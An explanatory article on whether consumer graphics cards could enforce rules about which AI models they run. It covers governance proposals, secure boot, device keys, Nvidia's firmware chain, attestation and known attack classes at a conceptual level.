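# Hardware security for consumer GPUs: attestation, enclaves, tamper response and self-destruction

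## What a graphics card would have to protect, and from whom

Hardware security for consumer GPUs concerns whether a graphics card can protect its keys, firmware and data, and enforce rules about its use, even against its owner. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once, which suits it to drawing images and running AI models. GPUs are the most common kind of accelerator, a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Shops sell consumer GPUs, such as Nvidia's GeForce line, to the public on cards for personal computers, while data-center accelerators go into servers.

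The rules in question, called model-level restrictions, limit which AI models a card may run or train, not who may own it. Consumer cards are relevant because they are good at AI work. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) judged Nvidia's leading gaming GPUs not dramatically less powerful for AI than its leading data-center GPUs, and arguably better value for money.

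### Where the proposals came from

Most of the current proposals go back to 2024. That January, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers introduced the term "on-chip governance" in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The term refers to secure mechanisms inside a chip that let a government apply a policy to it after the sale. The two main tools they had in mind were verification, which lets a chip's user make claims about a workload that somebody else can check, and operating licenses, which must be renewed regularly for the chip to keep working. They pointed out that much of the technology already exists. iPhones use it to block unauthorized apps, and many multiplayer games rely on a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. But commercial versions seldom have to withstand a well-resourced attacker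 with physical access to the hardware, and they estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden data-center chips.

In the same month, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, published a report on hardware-enabled governance that took licensing further. Under their "offline licensing" scheme, a GPU whose license has expired drops to 1% of its computing performance, according to the summary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

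A more ambitious design, flexHEG, followed in August 2024 in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), based on a concept by David Dalrymple. It pairs each accelerator with a checking processor and seals both inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The fuller version, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), gives the aim as resisting tampering even by states.

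Gaming cards have only a small place in these plans. CNAS wanted its mechanisms primarily on data-center chips and thought "some limited mechanisms" on consumer GPUs might be useful if export controls ever reached them. Even then, it would have preferred chip firms to make the two product lines more different. Aarne and Petrie think consumer cards could probably be exempt from flexHEG altogether. Anyone who wants model-level restrictions on a home computer is therefore using defenses designed for a setting with registered chips and regular inspections.

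### The parts of a card

A consumer graphics card is a small computer on its own circuit board. The GPU, a single piece of silicon (the die) in a protective package, sits in the middle. Separate memory chips surround it, and copper tracks in the board carry data between them and the GPU. Another small chip stores the VBIOS, which is firmware (low-level code that operates a device from within) that the card needs to start. The card plugs into the computer through a PCIe slot, and a program on the computer called the driver sends it work. When someone runs an AI model at home, the model's weights (the numbers that training produced and that define the model) travel from the disk through the computer's main memory and across the slot into the card's memory chips.

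The owner can reach nearly all of this. The driver is a file on the owner's disk. Firmware is better defended. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that a device with secure boot runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's digital signature, whereas anyone can modify or replace ordinary software. The owner can also take the board apart. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that reconfigured consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centers. It suggests "component pairing" as a countermeasure, in which the parts compare identifiers and stop working in an unfamiliar combination.

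A data-center accelerator has the same general layout, with a few differences that matter for security. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced together the security design of one, Nvidia's H100, by intercepting traffic between its driver and the chip and comparing it with Nvidia's patents. They found several small processors devoted wholly or partly to security, and a memory chip attached to the GPU that can store whether the GPU's protected mode is on. The H100's 80 GB of main memory is in the same package as the GPU.

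A GPU can only compute on unencrypted data, so the weights are readable in its memory while in use. Nvidia's scheme for the H100 encrypts data crossing the PCIe link and relies on the chip package to protect what is inside. Gu and colleagues treat an attacker who opens the package as out of scope, because doing so is technically difficult and quite likely to destroy the chip. On a consumer card, the traffic between the GPU and its memory runs over the open board. Tapping that traffic at full speed would still be hard, but it would not require cutting into a package, so a designer could not expect the H100's protections to work as well on a GeForce card.

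### Hashes, keys and certificates

Almost every mechanism in the following sections relies on some basic cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, its hash, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different hash, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify an exact piece of firmware or file of model weights. It can't be used to recognize a slightly altered copy, because changing the last digit of one weight gives the model a new hash but leaves its behavior practically the same.

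Digital signatures use a pair of keys, a private key that the holder keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. To sign a message *m*, the holder computes *s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*)), where H is the hash function. Anyone can check the signature by computing Verify(public key, H(*m*), *s*), which returns true only if *s* was made from that message with the matching private key. A signature shows who vouched for a message but leaves it readable, whereas encryption scrambles a message so that only the holder of the right key can read it.

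A public key on its own does not show whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder, such as a manufacturer's statement that a key belongs to one of its genuine GPUs. A second certificate can identify the holder of the key that signed the first, and so on up to a root key that the person checking already trusts.

A card may have to check signatures or make them, and the two tasks expose it to different attacks. To check a license or a firmware update, it needs only the issuer's public key. That key needn't be secret, but the owner must not be able to replace it, so O'Gara and colleagues would store it in memory that nobody can modify. To make signed statements about itself, the card needs a private key, which must stay secret. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of a chip that signs replies to distant servers to prove where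 it is. An owner who reads out the key can load it onto a chip elsewhere, which will then answer under the first chip's identity.

### Keeping secrets, proving what ran, preventing use

Calls for "secure" GPUs conflate three goals that need different defenses. One is keeping a secret from the card's owner, such as the card's private key or the weights of a model that a developer wants customers to use without being able to copy. The usual tools are encryption and an enclave, an isolated environment whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or change. A single failure can expose the secret permanently, because copies can't be recalled. Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a powerful model from a protected system may require compromising just one device.

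Proving what ran requires less of the hardware, because the owner remains free to do anything and the card only produces signed records for others to judge. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that verification cannot physically prevent a violation or make anyone agree to be verified. It works only when the other party can withhold something the owner wants. A government can block further chip sales to a company that stops reporting, and a game server can shut out a player whose computer fails the check. Someone running a downloaded model on an offline home computer needs nothing from another party, so a missing record has no consequences for them.

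Preventing forbidden use is the hardest of the three when the attacker owns the card, partly because the mechanism has to work unattended, every time, for as long as the card lasts. The attacker does not need to extract anything from it, only to make one check give the wrong result. In the most common physical attack on secure boot, according to Petrie and Aarne, the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature, so that an unprotected device accepts the bad signature. Aarne and Petrie expect that breaking rules on AI development would take a large number of compromised chips, but that a few would be enough to break rules on deployment or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), both of which people do at home with graphics cards.

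The chip also cannot tell whether a use is malicious, because that depends on what somebody does with the result. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching a computer system for vulnerabilities, where the computation is the same whether the person means to repair the flaws or exploit them. A card could enforce only rules about technical properties it can measure, such as which file is in memory or how much arithmetic a job has used.

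The most promising way around these problems is to keep the model itself secret. The flexHEG paper calls this controlled deployment: a developer releases a model only in encrypted form, for approved devices that will run it with its safeguards in place. An owner who defeats the card's checks but cannot obtain the decryption key still has no usable model. This seems sound, but it covers only models whose weights have never been public. If anyone can download the weights unencrypted, the card would have to recognize and block the model on its own.

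### The attackers

In the literature on these mechanisms, an "adversary" is anyone who tries to defeat them, such as a company evading regulations, in CNAS's example. Chip security has traditionally protected users against outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues observe that policing what a chip does implies a different threat model, in which the users themselves may be the attackers. Existing products are designed for the older purpose. The RAND report, as Ansari quotes it, found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", because Nvidia designed them for cloud computers that several customers share.

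Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers by their means. Commercial actors want to escape licensing costs or reporting duties. They mostly exploit logical weaknesses, such as badly enforced secure boot or flaws in the code that validates licenses, or rearrange workloads to look like something else. Signed firmware and a properly anchored secure boot can in principle stop them. Well-resourced non-state groups add selective physical attacks using commercially available equipment. They may disturb a chip's voltage to corrupt a license check, or use side channels to infer a secret key from its power draw or electromagnetic emissions. States have semiconductor laboratories that can open a chip's package, probe the circuits and even rewire them with a focused ion beam. Ansari thinks such work is too slow and costly to repeat on thousands of chips, and that a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture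 is the more serious threat from a state.

Attackers differ in whether they mind being caught, as well as in their means. A covert adversary breaks the rules only if nobody will find out, while an overt adversary does not mind being seen. According to Petrie and Aarne, a covert adversary can be countered with a tamper-evident enclosure, where interference leaves traces for an inspector to find. They say an overt adversary calls for a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker gets through. The distinction comes from CNAS, which described three settings: "minimally adversarial", where attackers spend little and greatly fear discovery; "covertly adversarial", where they spend substantially but still want to avoid being caught; and "openly adversarial", where they spend very heavily and are indifferent to discovery.

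This scale assumes that adversaries who spend more also tamper more openly, so it does not fit the owner of a gaming card. A hobbyist has little money but no reason to hide tampering, since no inspector will visit. Ansari recommends tamper evidence modeled on nuclear inspections as the standard, which depends on someone inspecting the hardware. Aarne and Petrie add that such inspections are generally feasible only where there is a record of who owns which chip. Seals that would deter a company with a data center are therefore close to useless on a card in someone's home. That card needs defenses against an owner who tampers openly, though perhaps only one with little money.

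A hobbyist's small budget may not protect the card. Ansari's argument that laboratory attacks do not scale holds when each chip needs its own hours under the microscope, but not for a class break, an attack that works on every device of a type at almost no extra cost once one person has found it. A well-equipped laboratory might spend months extracting a key that all cards of one model share, or finding a mistake in their firmware. If it then publishes a tool, hobbyists can repeat the attack without a laboratory's budget.

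## Device keys, signed firmware and secure boot

A license check or a rule about AI models would run as firmware on the card, so an owner who could load different firmware could leave the check out. The standard defense is secure boot, in which each piece of code verifies the signature on the next one before running it. This chain of checks starts with the root of trust, a small part of the chip that cannot be changed after manufacture and on which every later security check depends.

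### Starting up, step by step

When the chip powers on, a small processor runs a program from the boot ROM, a read-only memory whose contents are part of the chip's circuitry. Neither the owner nor the manufacturer can rewrite this program, so the design relies on it having no serious mistakes. Engineers keep it short to make mistakes less likely. Some chips allow limited corrections. SwitchBrew's *Fuses*, a page on a hobbyists' wiki, lists several patches to the boot code of the Nvidia Tegra chip in the Nintendo Switch, a games console. The factory burns such patches into new chips, so consoles already sold don't get them.

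The boot program needs a public key that the owner can't replace. Chips often keep it in fuses, tiny elements that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. A key for RSA, a common signature method, can be 3,072 bits long, so many designers burn in only its hash. The full key arrives with the firmware, and the boot program accepts it only if its hash matches the fuses. SwitchBrew lists eight 32-bit public-key registers on the Tegra chip, exactly enough for a 256-bit hash but far too little for an RSA key. The check works only if the manufacturer alone has the matching private key and the owner can't blow more fuses to change the stored hash.

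Next comes the signature check. Suppose the firmware *F* arrives with a public key *K*, a signature *s* and a version number *v*. In a simple design, the boot program runs *F* only if

H(*K*) = *h*, Verify(*K*, H(*F*), *s*) = true, and *v* > *c*,

where the fuses hold the key hash *h* and a version count *c*. The version number has to be part of the signed file, or the owner could edit it. Once *F* is running, it checks the next piece of firmware, and so on until the whole chip is up.

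The check is useful only if the code that runs is the code that passed. The owner could swap firmware held in the computer's main memory after the check, so a careful design copies the firmware into memory inside the chip before checking it. An attacker with lab equipment may also be able to stop the check from running properly. Researchers at WOOT, a workshop on attack techniques, showed five fault-injection attacks on the secure boot of a microcontroller with built-in countermeasures (USENIX, *WOOT '25 Technical Sessions*, 2025).

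Old firmware keeps its valid signature, so without the version count an owner could reinstall a release with publicly known flaws. Petrie and Aarne define rollback protection as a rule that a device runs only firmware whose version number is above a value stored in secure memory. Fuses suit this because a count stored in them can only go up.

Driver code by Courbot (2025), an Nvidia engineer, shows how the count works on the chips in RTX 30 cards. The driver reads a 32-bit fuse register and takes the position of the highest blown fuse as the version. If the third fuse is the highest one blown, the version is 3, and blowing the fourth permanently raises it to 4. Three of the chip's internal processors have 16 such registers each, so different pieces of firmware can have separate counts. A firmware file can carry several signatures, one for each fuse version it supports, and Courbot's loading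 code stops if none matches the fuses. An owner could delete that check from the open-source driver, but the boot ROM also uses the fuse version when it validates the signature.

Rollback protection works only if the count advances. Nvidia's *Bootloader ratcheting*, a guide for its automotive chips, describes start-up software that burns the next fuse only if the customer has opted in and the chip's voltage and temperature are suitable. Otherwise it continues booting and tries again next time. That is sensible for a car manufacturer, who wants the protection. An owner who did not want it might be able to keep the voltage or temperature outside the permitted range. More simply, the owner could decline to update, because the count can rise only after newer software has reached the card. An offline machine can therefore keep running old firmware indefinitely.

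### A private key for each card

The private key with which a card signs statements about itself has to differ from every other card's, or extracting it once would be a class break. The usual place for it is again a set of fuses. On the H100, Gu and colleagues report, the factory burns in a unique identity key that only one of the chip's security processors, SEC2, can read. The chip does not use this key for its routine statements. It mixes its fused secret with hashes of the firmware to derive a second private key, roughly

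*attestation key* = KDF(*fused secret*, H(*firmware*)),

where KDF is a function that turns a secret into a new key. The identity key signs a certificate for the derived one. If somebody alters the firmware that goes into the calculation, the chip derives a different key, which the old certificate does not cover.

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, lets a device derive its key from small physical variations in its hardware instead of storing it. The common on-chip type uses SRAM, the fast memory inside processors. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on microscopic differences between its transistors. Most cells settle the same way every time, so the pattern works as a fingerprint. A few do not, so the chip stores correction data that lets it rebuild the same key at each start. Some designers instead build the PUF into an enclosure around the electronics,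 so that opening it destroys the key.

The two methods differ most when the chip is off. Blown fuses are lasting physical changes that a laboratory may be able to see if it opens the package. An SRAM PUF leaves no key in an unpowered chip, and Petrie and Aarne say its main purpose is to resist this kind of passive scanning. Fuse keys may also leak from the factory. If a machine on the production line generates them, anyone who copied its records would have every card's key without opening a card. A PUF key originates inside the chip, and only the public half needs to leave, but a fuse design can get the same benefit if the chip generates its own random key and burns it into the fuses.

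A PUF has much less of an advantage once the chip is running. To sign anything, the chip has to load either kind of key into working circuits, where faulty firmware might disclose it or an attacker might infer it from the power draw. A PUF also adds its own risks, because badly designed correction data can reveal part of the key and code that runs early enough could read the start-up pattern directly. The owner of a graphics card can try software attacks for years at no cost, so strict limits on which circuits can read the key probably matter more than where the key comes from.

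### What is public about Nvidia's chips

Besides thousands of arithmetic units, Nvidia's GPUs contain many small control processors that handle functions such as video decoding, power and security. The older type is called Falcon. In 2016 the company began replacing it with processors based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. A chipset typically has 10 to 40 of these cores, according to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), a summary of a talk by an Nvidia vice president.

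The most powerful of them is the GPU System Processor, or GSP. The driver used to set the GPU's control registers itself. Now it sends the GSP general requests, and the GSP turns them into register settings. This requires access to everything in the GPU, including the memory and display controllers. The GSP would be an obvious place for a check on AI models because it can reach the memory that holds the weights, but a mistake in its firmware could expose everything it can access. RISC-V International also describes a separation kernel, a small program that divides a control processor into partitions so that a fault in one does not spread to the others.

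Much of the public detail about how a GeForce card starts comes from nova-core, an open-source Linux driver to which Nvidia engineers contribute. Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* explains that on the RTX 30 generation, firmware in the chip's boot ROM first reads the VBIOS and starts several control processors before the driver loads. The VBIOS includes FWSEC, a program that verifies other firmware after a reset. *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, also in the kernel documentation, uses GA102, the chip in the RTX 3080 and 3090, as its example and notes a difference in how consumer GPUs clear their memory at start-up.

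The driver then delivers a signed program called Booter to SEC2. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, SEC2 copies Booter into its own memory, its boot ROM verifies the signature, and Booter then authenticates and starts the GSP's main firmware. The CPU can supply the files but cannot grant them high privileges. According to Courbot's code, these processors can also run unsigned programs, but without privileges.

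The newest chips, Hopper (the H100's generation) and its successor Blackwell, have a simpler sequence. A Foundation Security Processor starts from its own boot ROM at power-on. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver then sends it one message with the location of the next firmware, its hash, a signature and a public key. Because the key comes with the file, the signature check is useful only if the chip can recognize the key. The documentation does not explain how the chip does this, but the normal method would be to check the key against a hash stored in ROM or fuses.

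Blackwell includes gaming chips such as GB202, which is used in the RTX 5090. According to Tabi (2026), in a message to the Linux kernel mailing list, GB202's firmware comes with a 48-byte hash, a 96-byte signature and a 97-byte public key. The H100's signature and key take 384 bytes each. GB202's shorter lengths match those of elliptic-curve signatures, a more compact alternative to RSA, with 384-bit (48-byte) numbers. A signature consists of two such numbers, and a public key consists of two plus a format byte.

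Nvidia also now writes selected components of its most sensitive firmware in SPARK instead of C. In C, a small mistake can let an attacker write outside the intended memory. SPARK is a restricted form of the language Ada that lets programmers state what the code must do and prove mathematically that it does so. *NVIDIA*, a case study by AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, describes a trial at the end of 2018 in which a small team converted nearly all of two C programs in three months. One of the programs was a root of trust for other security processors. Nvidia had five developers trained in SPARK when the trial ended and more than fifty by the second quarter of 2022. They were using it to authenticate the overall GPU firmware image and for parts of the boot ROM. An Nvidia manager estimated that about 70% of common vulnerabilities can't occur in SPARK code.

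These guarantees are strong but narrow. Much of the work proves the absence of run-time errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. Only some of it proves that the code meets its specification, and those proofs don't catch cases missing from the specification. When SPARK code calls a C routine, Nvidia's engineers have to test the results because they can't prove them, according to AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025), which reports on their talk at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Proofs about the code also don't help if a voltage glitch makes the processor skip an instruction.

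The evidence that this applies to GeForce cards is uneven. Signed firmware, a boot ROM that checks it and version fuses are all well documented for the RTX 30 generation, and Tabi's figures show that signed firmware continues on the RTX 5090's chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to ship a billion of RISC-V cores in 2024* dates the RISC-V GSP to the Turing architecture, the basis of the RTX 20 cards, and Courbot's driver code handles RISC-V cores on the RTX 30 chips. Nvidia's abstract in DEF CON's *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?* (2025) places the older Falcon processors in nearly all its GPU products, but gives the range of 10 to 40 cores without a figure for gaming chips. AdaCore writes of GPU firmware in general. GeForce cards probably share the SPARK code, an inference from Nvidia's reuse of one software stack across more than 30 control applications. The identity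 key is the least certain, because Gu and colleagues write that each Nvidia GPU gets one but examined only the H100.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Outsiders cannot inspect most of Nvidia's security design, but they can inspect two open-source roots of trust, OpenTitan and Caliptra. Google and several partners announced OpenTitan in 2019, and lowRISC, a British nonprofit, manages it. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center designs. Both use RISC-V processors.

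OpenTitan's first design is a standalone security chip with its own boot ROM, fuses and cryptographic circuits. It has many defenses against physical attacks. For example, two copies of its processor run the same instructions, and a mismatch raises an alarm. Caliptra is a block that designers build into a larger data-center chip, such as a CPU or GPU, where it holds the chip's identity, verifies firmware and records hashes of what the chip loads. Its fuses store a secret encrypted under another key in the chip's circuitry, so an attacker can't recover the secret by reading the fuses alone.

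Caliptra looks like the better fit for a graphics card, because the owner of a card with a separate security chip could cut the tracks between that chip and the GPU or feed it false signals. A design can also combine the two approaches. Nvidia's engineers wrote in ACM Queue that the H100's root of trust is on the die. Gu and colleagues found that, where a board also has an external Microchip controller, both the controller and the on-die root of trust check the security processor's firmware.

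Both projects also let the hardware's buyer hold its own signing keys for some of the software, which is useful to a cloud company that does not want to depend entirely on its suppliers. A card meant to restrict its owner would have to reserve those keys for the manufacturer or a regulator. Publishing a design does not prove that a factory followed it, so Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the published design of such a processor with physical scans of randomly selected chips.

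### How the chain fails without physical tampering

A signature identifies who released the firmware but doesn't guarantee that the firmware is secure. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's software encrypted the contents of commands between the driver and the GSP but left most of the accompanying metadata readable. An attacker who controlled the host computer could see which calls were in progress, and could repeat or skip some of them by altering the markers that control their order. Secure boot worked as intended but didn't prevent this, because the weakness was in Nvidia's own software. The researchers did not take over the GPU this way, and they reported the problems to Nvidia.

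A mistake in the boot ROM is worse, since everything else depends on it. In 2018 hackers published one in the Nintendo Switch's Tegra chip. Data sent over USB in the chip's recovery mode could overflow a buffer before any signature check, so owners could run whatever code they liked. Nvidia could fix the flaw in new chips but not in the millions already sold. A comparable flaw in a GPU would be a class break affecting every card with that boot ROM.

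The manufacturer can also sign faulty firmware. Version 1.6.0 of Nvidia's Hopper firmware made GPUs more likely to disappear from the PCIe bus when the power was cycled, a fault that version 1.7.0 fixed (Nvidia, 2025). This was a reliability problem, but a release with a broken license check would also have passed the signature check. Faulty releases make rollback protection awkward to manage. Once one has advanced the fuses, its users can't go back to the version that worked. But if the manufacturer waits to advance the fuses until it is sure of a release, owners have longer to save and install an older one with a vulnerability they can exploit.

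### The 2022 theft of Nvidia's certificates

The remaining danger is theft of the private key that signs the firmware. Something related happened to Nvidia in February 2022, when a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into its systems. Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security* reported that the group threatened to publish what it had taken unless Nvidia removed the cryptocurrency-mining limits from its RTX 30 cards. The group leaked about 20 GB of a claimed 1 TB, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. The leak included two code-signing certificates, valid from 2011 to 2014 and from 2015 to 2018, but the damage came from their private keys, since certificates are normally public.

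These keys could sign Windows drivers and ordinary programs, and criminals soon used them. *Malware now using stolen NVIDIA code signing certificates* (Dissent, 2022) relayed a report of signed backdoors and hacking tools, including the password stealer Mimikatz. Both certificates had expired, but Windows made exceptions to keep old hardware working. It accepted drivers with a certificate issued before July 29, 2015 by a supported authority, as Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) explained, and the certificate that expired in 2014 qualified. For certificates issued after that date, Windows also required a timestamp, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*. Newer versions of Windows 10 with Secure Boot enabled required drivers to have an extended-validation certificate, for which the applicant must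 pass a thorough identity check, and neither of Nvidia's was of that kind, as *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* noted.

The certificates could not sign firmware that a GPU would accept. Windows trusts a driver's certificate because it leads back to an authority on Microsoft's list, whereas a GPU's boot ROM relies on a key that Nvidia chose for the chip. The theft therefore did not break secure boot on any card, and the certificates do not show whether the thieves also got a firmware key. A forged driver signature is also of little use to a graphics card's owner, who can already change the drivers on their own computer.

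A stolen firmware key would be far more serious. The thief could sign firmware with every restriction removed and give it any version number, so the rollback fuses would not stop it. If the chip had fuses for spare keys, Nvidia could release an update that disabled the stolen key and switched to another. But each card would have to install that update, and an owner who wanted the unrestricted firmware would have good reason to refuse it.

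## Attestation: how a card proves what it is

Secure boot controls which firmware a card runs, but it doesn't let anyone else check what is running. Attestation does this by having the chip produce a signed statement of its identity and the firmware and settings it is running. Nvidia developed it for cloud customers, who want to know that a GPU they never see is genuine before they send it private data. Anyone enforcing a rule about AI models would need the same assurance about the card's firmware.

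### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a customer rents an H100 in the cloud. A program the customer trusts, called the verifier, chooses a random number, or nonce, and sends it to the GPU with a request for measurements, which are hashes of the firmware and settings. In Nvidia's format the nonce is 32 bytes long, so the same number will practically never come up twice. The messages follow SPDM, a standard that hardware components use to identify themselves to each other. According to *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (2023), a component may leave its measurements unsigned, although the requester usually demands a signature. An unsigned reply would be useless here because software on the host computer could change it on the way to the verifier.

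The H100 returns 64 measurement records, Gu and colleagues found, along with data that identifies its driver and firmware versions. Leaving out some formatting, the signature on this report is

*s* = Sign(*AK*, H(*n* ‖ *m*₁ ‖ … ‖ *m*₆₄ ‖ *v*)),

where *n* is the nonce, *m*₁ to *m*₆₄ are the measurements, *v* is the version data and ‖ joins the pieces end to end. *AK* is the private attestation key, which the chip derives from its fused secret and its firmware.

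Without the nonce, the owner could save one good report, install different firmware and send the old report every time. The measurements reveal the change in firmware, and without them the signature would prove only that the message came from a genuine GPU. The verifier uses the version data to choose which release to compare the measurements with, and the owner can't relabel one release as another because the signature covers the label. *AK* prevents anyone without the chip's secret from signing a report.

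The verifier must still determine whether *AK* belongs to a real GPU. It checks a chain of five certificates, two supplied by the GPU and three by the driver. The last is Nvidia's root certificate, which is self-signed. A malicious driver could therefore send a complete chain of its own, ending in a false root, to certify a "GPU" that exists only in software. To prevent this, the verifier discards the root it receives and uses its own copy of Nvidia's.

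A certificate chain can also remain valid after somebody steals the key it certifies, so the verifier checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. This check matters more than usual because the certificates hardly ever expire. In a sample result from Intel (2026), which runs a service that checks Nvidia GPUs, the expiry date for a Blackwell GPU's chain is December 31, 9999. But Nvidia can revoke only keys that it knows are stolen, so a thief who uses one discreetly may never be stopped.

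Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that a correctly configured GPU should produce. Nvidia generates these values with each driver and VBIOS build, according to its *Introduction* to the service that distributes them. The verifier downloads the signed lists of reference values for the versions in *v*, checks their certificates, and looks up each *m*ᵢ among the values allowed for that component. If any measurement doesn't match, the GPU fails. This step catches genuine Nvidia firmware that is the wrong version or has the wrong settings, which a signature check alone would miss.

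A customer can run the verifier locally or send the evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed verdict. Even a local verifier has to get the reference values and revocation status from Nvidia. If all the checks succeed, the customer can mark the GPU as ready. In full confidential-computing mode, the driver refuses work until the GPU is marked ready, but according to Nvidia's release notes, users can also set the ready flag by hand. This is harmless when the check exists to protect the user, but a check meant to restrict the user would need a flag that the user couldn't set.

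### What the measurements leave out

The name "driver measurements" is misleading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user loaded a modified version of Nvidia's kernel driver and was surprised that attestation still succeeded. A reply explained that the measurements cover the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver itself, which runs on the computer's main processor.

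Cloud customers close this gap with a second attestation from the processor. Nvidia's scheme relies on a confidential virtual machine, an enclave large enough for a whole operating system, and the processor signs measurements of the virtual machine's contents. In its documentation, Intel recommends combining the two reports and warns that a GPU alone is not a complete enclave. On a home computer without such an enclave, a card could accurately report its own firmware while the owner ran any driver they liked.

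Hashes also describe the firmware as the chip loaded it, so they stay the same if an attacker later takes control of that firmware through a bug. The report does not identify the computer that contains the GPU, which allowed the TEE.fail attack to use borrowed attestation reports.

The GPU treats model weights as data, and none of the 64 records is a hash of them. This is the most important omission for model-level restrictions. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) added such a hash on a machine with an Intel processor and an H100. Software inside a confidential virtual machine hashes the model, the inputs and the outputs as it uses them. It adds the GPU's attestation result, and the processor signs the combined record. Training data was harder to handle because it often doesn't fit in protected memory and the software reads it in random order, so *PAL\*M* used a multiset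 hash, which gives the same result whatever order the data is read in. Common operations took less than 11% longer than with confidential computing alone.

Such a record can show that a company ran the model it said it ran, or trained on the data it declared, but not that it ran nothing else, because the same GPU could later run another model without making a record. The design also assumes that nobody taps the memory wiring or swaps the GPU, and the owner of a home computer could do both.

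### Which cards can do it

The answer in a 2024 forum thread, *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, was "effectively just Hopper", the H100's generation. The previous generation had only a proof of concept. By August 2025, Nvidia's release notes for confidential computing also covered two Blackwell products, the B200 data-center accelerator and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition. The RTX PRO 6000 is much closer to a gaming card. Its memory chips are outside the GPU package, as on a GeForce card, and according to the release notes, it encrypts the traffic between them and the GPU.

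Not every Blackwell product supports confidential computing. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI developers, uses the GB10 chip, which combines a Blackwell GPU with an Arm processor. According to the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, the DGX Spark does not support confidential computing, and the limitation is specific to that chip.

Neither Nvidia's release notes nor Intel's list of supported GPUs includes a GeForce card. However, Nvidia's white paper on the architecture lists the RTX 5090 under GB202, the same die used in the RTX PRO 6000. The RTX 5090 has 170 working blocks of arithmetic units and the RTX PRO 6000 has 188, but manufacturers routinely sell one die in several versions with different parts enabled. The circuits for confidential computing are therefore probably present in every RTX 5090. Nvidia has not said publicly whether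 or how it switches them off.

Whether attestation could be added to cards already sold depends partly on how Nvidia disables the feature. An update could turn it on if it is disabled in firmware, but not if the factory blows a fuse, which is permanent. The card would also need a private identity key and a certificate from Nvidia, and no public document confirms that GeForce cards have either. Without a key from the factory, an update would have to create one on a card already in the owner's hands, and Nvidia would have no reliable way to tell that card from an imitation.

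Nvidia has a commercial reason to leave the full confidential mode out of gaming cards, because the mode does not work with the functions that share data between AI or scientific code and graphics systems such as DirectX and Vulkan. On Blackwell data-center GPUs, however, Nvidia's monitoring software can attest the hardware even when confidential mode is off. A gaming card could therefore, in principle, sign reports about its firmware and still run games normally.

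### Fingerprints instead of keys

Two groups tried in 2026 to learn something about a GPU without any key from its manufacturer. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured tiny differences in the time that parts of a GPU take to reach memory. Some of a GPU's streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the blocks of arithmetic units mentioned above, are farther than others from a given part of the memory system, so their reads take longer. A program without special privileges can time reads from each SM and map the delays. It then reduces the map to summary statistics and hashes them into a small certificate, which a verifier can check without a GPU.

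The researchers tested five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200, a B200, an RTX PRO 6000 and an RTX 5090. The RTX 5090's map was stable. Over six hours at full load, the typical SM's delay varied by 0.09 clock cycles, and every later map had a correlation of at least 0.9997 with the first. The maps also showed the layout of the larger chips. The B200 has two dies in one package, and reads that crossed between them took about 30 cycles longer. This difference would make it hard for a cloud company to charge for a B200 and supply an older GPU without being detected.

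To test whether the map could identify a card, Alpay and Alpay took the timings of all 358 SMs on the RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 and removed differences in overall speed. A simple classifier then assigned every SM to the right card. These cards are easier to tell apart than two of the same model, because they have different numbers of SMs and different amounts of cache. The experiment gives no error rate for telling one RTX 5090 from another, which identifying an individual card requires. They rely on earlier research for that.

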